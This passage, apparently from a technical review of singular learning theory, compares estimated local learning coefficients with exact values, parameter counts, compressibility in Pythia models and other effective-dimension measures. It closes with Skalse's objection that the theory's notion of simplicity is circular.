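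Many applications only need to know which of two networks has the higher LLC. For these, Hitchcock and Hoogland calculated an order preservation rate, the proportion of pairs whose estimates were in the same order as their true values. In the larger networks, the RMSProp and Adam-like samplers had high rates over the widest range of step sizes. They also ordered networks well at step sizes too small for accurate estimates, so biased estimates can still rank networks correctly.

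The ranking task was fairly easy, though. The widths in the 10-million-parameter class ranged from 500 to 2,000, and λ grows roughly with the square of the width, so many pairs must have had very different coefficients. The rate is weaker evidence of whether a sampler can detect a change of a few percent within one network during training.

No convergence theorem yet explains these results. Hitchcock and Hoogland add that even a proof for a bounded parameter space would not explain them, because the experiments do not strictly confine the chains to a bounded region.

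### Harsher degeneracy

Deep linear networks cover only a mild range of degeneracy. The codimension of the set of optimal parameters is the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. Lehalleur and Rimányi observed that in deep linear networks λ always equals half the local codimension. In other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, the optimal set consists of two lines and has codimension 1, but λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that this difference limits how far results from linear networks apply to other models.

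In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) developed an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial loss with two parameters. They applied it to small networks that use the same 2×2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each value to a fixed power between layers. Two parameters determine the matrix, and the true function is zero. With one layer, the only optimal setting has both parameters at zero, so half the codimension is 1, but λ is 3/4.

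They then ran SGLD with five chains of 10,000 steps, using the same settings throughout. These are the results for networks that square their values between layers:

| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

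With third and fourth powers, the estimates were again too low wherever an exact value was available. SGLD failed numerically in the three largest configurations.

The settings probably explain much of the error. Where the loss is flat, SGLD moves like a random walk whose variance in each direction is the step size times the number of steps. Here the variance was 10⁻⁵ × 10,000 = 0.1, so a typical chain moved about 0.3 along each parameter. With five layers, the loss rises as roughly the 62nd power of distance in its steepest direction. If nβ is 1,000, the loss barely affects the sampler until it is about 0.9 from the optimum. Raising nβ to 100,000 only reduces this distance to about 0.83. Most samples would therefore have come from the flat region around the optimum, where the excess loss is close to zero. Longer chains might do much better, but settings that work for a mild degeneracy can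 fail badly for a severe one.

### Nonlinear networks

Tests on larger nonlinear networks have had to use approximate theoretical values. At a 2023 hackathon, a team estimated the coefficient for networks trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p). The networks had between about 500 and 8,000 neurons. The theoretical effective dimension is 4p for an idealised network that solves the task with one circuit, a self-contained mechanism for computing the answer. The estimates were close to 8p but grew almost linearly with p, as the theory predicts.

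The factor of two could be an error in the estimates or a real difference between the trained networks and the idealised one. The team suggested that the solutions near the trained parameters use at least two circuits, since every network had learned at least four. However, the estimates varied little with the number of circuits. For p = 53, networks with four to seven circuits had estimates within about 10% of one another.

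The team also trained networks on random tables of answers, which a network can only memorise. For table sizes p up to 25, the estimates grew with p² and matched the number of memorised examples, apart from a constant offset. The estimator could therefore distinguish a general solution from memorisation, though its absolute accuracy remained uncertain.

Exact values for deep nonlinear networks may become available. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) divides the input space into regions and concludes that the coefficients of ReLU networks are equivalent to those of linear ones. If so, researchers could repeat the linear benchmarks on ReLU networks, which people use in practice.

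## Comparing estimates with parameter counts

The clearest comparison between λ and the parameter count d comes from networks where theory gives λ exactly. For linear networks made of 4×4 layers, with data from the zero map, Aoyagi's formula gives these global coefficients:

| Layers | Parameters (d) | λ | Effective dimension (2λ) | 2λ/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 100% |
| 2 | 32 | 6 | 12 | 38% |
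| 3 | 48 | 5.5 | 11 | 23% |
| 4 | 64 | 5 | 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 5 | 10 | 0.6% |

The single layer is a regular model, so 2λ equals d. Each extra layer adds 16 parameters, but λ falls until it reaches 5 at four layers, then stays there. These values are for the most degenerate solutions. At solutions where one layer is zero and the others are invertible, λ is 8 at any depth, so training a deeper network does not guarantee a lower coefficient.

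Furman and Lau plotted the formula for random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers. λ again fell with depth while the parameter count rose, but partly because of how they built the networks. They drew each width at random between 100 and 2,000, then drew the rank of the map at random between zero and the narrowest width. The narrowest of three widths averages about 575, and the narrowest of 800 averages about 102. The deeper networks therefore tended to compute maps of lower rank, and lower rank alone reduces λ. The 4×4 example keeps the map and the width fixed, so it isolates the effect of depth.

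Width can have a similarly weak effect in nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives a bound for networks with one hidden layer and describes it as a shopping problem. If the true function is zero, every hidden unit is redundant. The budget is then the number of weights into the hidden units, and the number of weights out of them limits how many items the shopper can buy. The prices are the orders of the activation function's nonzero derivatives at zero, and the shopper buys the cheapest items first. The number of items bought, including fractions of items, is an upper bound on 2λ.

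For tanh with one input and one output, there is one item of each size 1, 3, 5 and so on. The bound on 2λ is the largest number of items, counting fractions, whose sizes add up to the number of hidden units. For Watanabe's network with two hidden units, that is the item of size 1 and a third of the item of size 3, or 4/3 items, which gives the correct λ of 2/3. A network with 100 hidden units has 200 parameters, but 2λ is 10 because the ten sizes 1 + 3 + … + 19 add up to 100. Quadrupling the number of units only doubles 2λ, to 20. The bound matches the known exact values when there is one input, but it can be too high when there are more.

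### Early estimates for trained networks

For networks trained on real data, researchers have only estimates of λ. In work from 2023 and 2024, Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,863,690 parameters on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained it 80 times with ordinary SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to seek regions of low free energy. All the estimates of λ were on the order of 1,000, and they were lower for entropy-SGD than for SGD, as the theory predicts. They also trained a two-layer transformer with 3,355,016 parameters on text. Its estimates were stable across ten training runs and equal to a small fraction of the parameter count.

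Taken literally, the MNIST result gives an effective dimension of about 2,000, or 0.1% of the parameter count. That figure cannot be checked, because the true λ is unknown for both networks. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. With γ = 100 and chains of 400 steps, a direction needed a curvature of about 0.04 to contribute half its full share. With γ = 1 and a long enough chain, that threshold would be more than 200 times lower, and the estimate could include many more directions. The transformer experiment used a different temperature, step size and chain length, so the two fractions are not directly comparable.

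An estimate can fall well below d/2 even when the model has no degeneracy. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted 500 data points with polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so λ should be (k + 1)/2. The estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval.

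The estimate is probably low because many directions are too flat for the sampler to detect. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 raises the mean squared error by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This direction adds 1/2 to λ but almost nothing to the estimate. Above degree 499, there are also too few data points to determine all the coefficients. Lakkapragada instead suggests that the model is singular because different coefficients can give the same function on a restricted interval, but this is impossible because two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points.

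The estimate would be easier to interpret if it levelled off once it included all the important directions. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, looked for such a plateau in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They measured the curvature of the loss around each of its 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks on a bracket-matching task, then calculated what the estimator would return at different values of nβ/γ if the loss were quadratic. Raising nβ/γ from 10⁴ to 10⁶ multiplied the typical estimate by about 15. The curvatures had no gap between constrained and free directions, so the estimate kept growing and no single value stood out as the effective dimension.

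Ordinary SGLD also moved each weight in this model by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back toward their starting values strongly enough to prevent this made the samples almost independent of the loss.

Averaging only the last 60 draws instead of every step typically made the estimates 1.9 times as large but barely changed the ranking of the components. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.994.

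### Differences at a fixed parameter count

LLC estimates can differ between trained networks that have the same architecture and therefore the same parameter count. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR10 dataset while varying one training setting at a time. They tried learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9, with five random seeds for each value. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Most of the networks reached a training loss of about zero, so neither training loss nor parameter count could distinguish those networks. Stronger L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also lowered the estimate.

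Lau and colleagues rely on relative values here because they have no true value to calibrate the estimates against. They chose the sampler's settings once for each set of experiments and kept them fixed, so this comparison is much fairer than one between the MNIST network and the transformer.

A lower estimate does not prove that λ is lower, because the chains were too short for flat directions to contribute fully. A direction needed a curvature of about 0.25 to contribute half its full share, and much flatter directions contributed roughly in proportion to their curvature. A training method that finds less curved minima would therefore lower the estimate even if λ stayed the same. In the experiments, differences in the estimate were associated with differences in test accuracy, but they may reflect curvature rather than λ.

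Estimates can also distinguish parts of one network. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues compared each component's estimate with how much the model's predictions changed when they removed that component's output. The rank correlation was 0.64. Some of this could reflect parameter count, because the MLP blocks are much larger than the attention heads. If the 16 MLP blocks came first in both rankings and the order was otherwise random, the correlation would be about 0.3. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

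### Compressing Pythia models

A network with a low λ should tolerate less precise weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first proved that two parties who share a model can encode n examples in a message that is, to leading order, λ log n longer than one using a code based on the true distribution.

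They then used a less formal argument to connect λ to quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. If the spacing between values is h, each possible rounded network represents a cell of parameter space with a volume of about h^d. For the cell to fit inside the region where the loss rises by less than ε, its volume must be no larger than that region's, which is proportional to ε^λ when the multiplicity is 1. The largest allowed spacing is therefore about ε^(λ/d). The number of values per weight is proportional to 1/h, so

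bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

A cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit. For the two-parameter loss w₁², λ/d is 1/4, so the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But keeping the loss below ε requires a spacing of about √ε for w₁, which takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits, while w₂ needs none. The formula gives the average over the two weights. Ordinary quantisation cannot achieve this average because its uniform grid uses as many bits for w₂ as for w₁.

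Urdshals and colleagues rounded the models' weights to evenly spaced levels, choosing the range of the levels to minimise the loss. They recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more levels. For each model, a straight line fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98 over a selected range of checkpoints.

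The theory predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, is linear in λ. The number of levels should therefore grow exponentially with λ, but the plots and straight-line fits use the number of levels, not its logarithm. The fits do not rule out the theory, because an exponential looks nearly straight over a short range. If the number of levels tripled across evenly spaced values of λ, a straight line would fit an exact exponential with an R² of 0.98. An R² of 0.98 therefore cannot distinguish the two relationships unless the number of levels more than triples.

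The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the formula. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the predicted number of bits per weight is λ/d. The estimates were in the hundreds for models of every size, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight for the largest model. Changes in λ during training would then have no visible effect on quantisation. The formula omits constants and applies only to small ε, so the experiment supports a correlation between the estimate and compressibility but not the formula.

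Training time could also explain much of the correlation. The number of levels and the LLC both generally rose during training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gave curves similar to those plotted against the LLC. Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, models with higher estimates were usually harder to compress, but the relationship flattened late in the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The pruning results were too irregular for them to make a comparison.

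Urdshals and colleagues say that their estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. They describe estimates in the hundreds as unrealistic for networks this large. They used γ = 300 and nβ = 30 throughout, because the theoretically justified temperature did not give stable estimates. The step size fell from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and models with at least a billion parameters had chains of 100 steps instead of 200. The similar estimates across sizes are therefore not evidence that λ stays constant as models grow. They focused on comparing checkpoints of one model, where the settings were the same.

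### Harder tasks

Lakkapragada also tested whether estimates rise with the difficulty of the task. One experiment used linear networks that compress 100 inputs to r numbers and expand those to 100 outputs. For a target of rank r, the exact λ is r(200 − r)/2, or 100r − 0.5r². A quadratic fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². Both coefficients are about 13–14% too small, but their ratio is nearly correct. The parameter count d is 200r, so 2λ/d falls from almost 1 at rank 1 to 1/2 at rank 100. The estimates followed this fall, which can't be seen from the parameter count alone.

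In another experiment, ReLU autoencoders learned to reproduce data that varied in r dimensions, using a bottleneck of r neurons. The estimates of λ grew linearly with r (R² = 0.998). This result is weaker evidence for the advantage of λ over the parameter count, because the parameter count also grows linearly with r as the bottleneck widens.

### Other effective dimensions

Several other quantities are also called effective dimension. One is the rank of the Hessian, which is never more than 2λ. Another, which the physicist David MacKay introduced in 1992, counts steep directions as almost 1 and flat ones as almost 0. As with the LLC estimator, the settings nβ and γ determine how steep a direction must be to count.

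For a quadratic loss, 2λ̂ is exactly MacKay's count. The theoretical quantities differ when the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. For w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, MacKay's count is 0 at every setting, while 2λ is 1/2. In practice, the estimator may not capture this difference. When Ji and colleagues kept their samples close enough to preserve Pythia-1B's predictions, the leading correction to the quadratic calculation was typically 0.03% of the estimate at nβ/γ = 10⁴, so the estimate in that region contained almost no information beyond curvature.

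The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning is a different measure. It is the smallest number of dimensions that still gives good performance when fine-tuning is restricted to a subspace of the parameters. Urdshals and colleagues cite a result for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, in which training 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a task.

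The two notions are related in an idealised case where the solutions to the new task form a flat surface and the loss curves upward in c directions away from it. A random subspace then needs c dimensions to be sure of meeting that surface, and 2λ for the new task is also c. But the intrinsic dimension measures how many dimensions of change are needed to reach a chosen level of performance on one additional task. It does not measure how tightly the original training data constrain all 335 million weights. Urdshals and colleagues consider it unclear how the intrinsic dimension relates to the pretrained model's effective dimension.

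### Skalse's objection

Singular learning theory is often summarised as showing that learning prefers simple solutions. Levine uses "simple" to mean having a smaller λ, not fewer parameters. Joar Skalse objected in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that this definition makes the explanation circular. A low λ means a solution is simple for a particular parameterisation, so a preference for low λ does not explain why neural networks learn functions that people would independently call simple.

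The one-parameter model w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x) illustrates the problem. Its λ is 1/2 for the identity function f₁ but only 1/16 for the random lookup table f₂. The lookup table's coefficient is low because the squared error grows only as w¹⁶ near w = 0. Replacing the exponent 8 with k changes that coefficient to 1/(2k), so the model's designer can make it as small as they like.

Lau and colleagues, who came up with the example, accept the objection in general. They distinguish complexity within a model, which both λ and the parameter count measure, from complexity that does not depend on the model, such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. They agree that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain a preference for functions that are simple in the second sense.

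They reply that the example is contrived. Its parameter only blends two functions that someone chose in advance, whereas a neural network's parameters define the algorithm it runs and so act more like source code. They conjecture that λ might therefore be partly independent of the model for neural networks, or for some broader class of models, but leave this to future work.

Lakkapragada mentions a task with sinusoidal data on which a wide ReLU network, meant to represent memorisation, had a lower estimate than a linear model built from sine and cosine functions, meant to represent the general solution. This suggests caution about using estimates to rank solutions across architectures.
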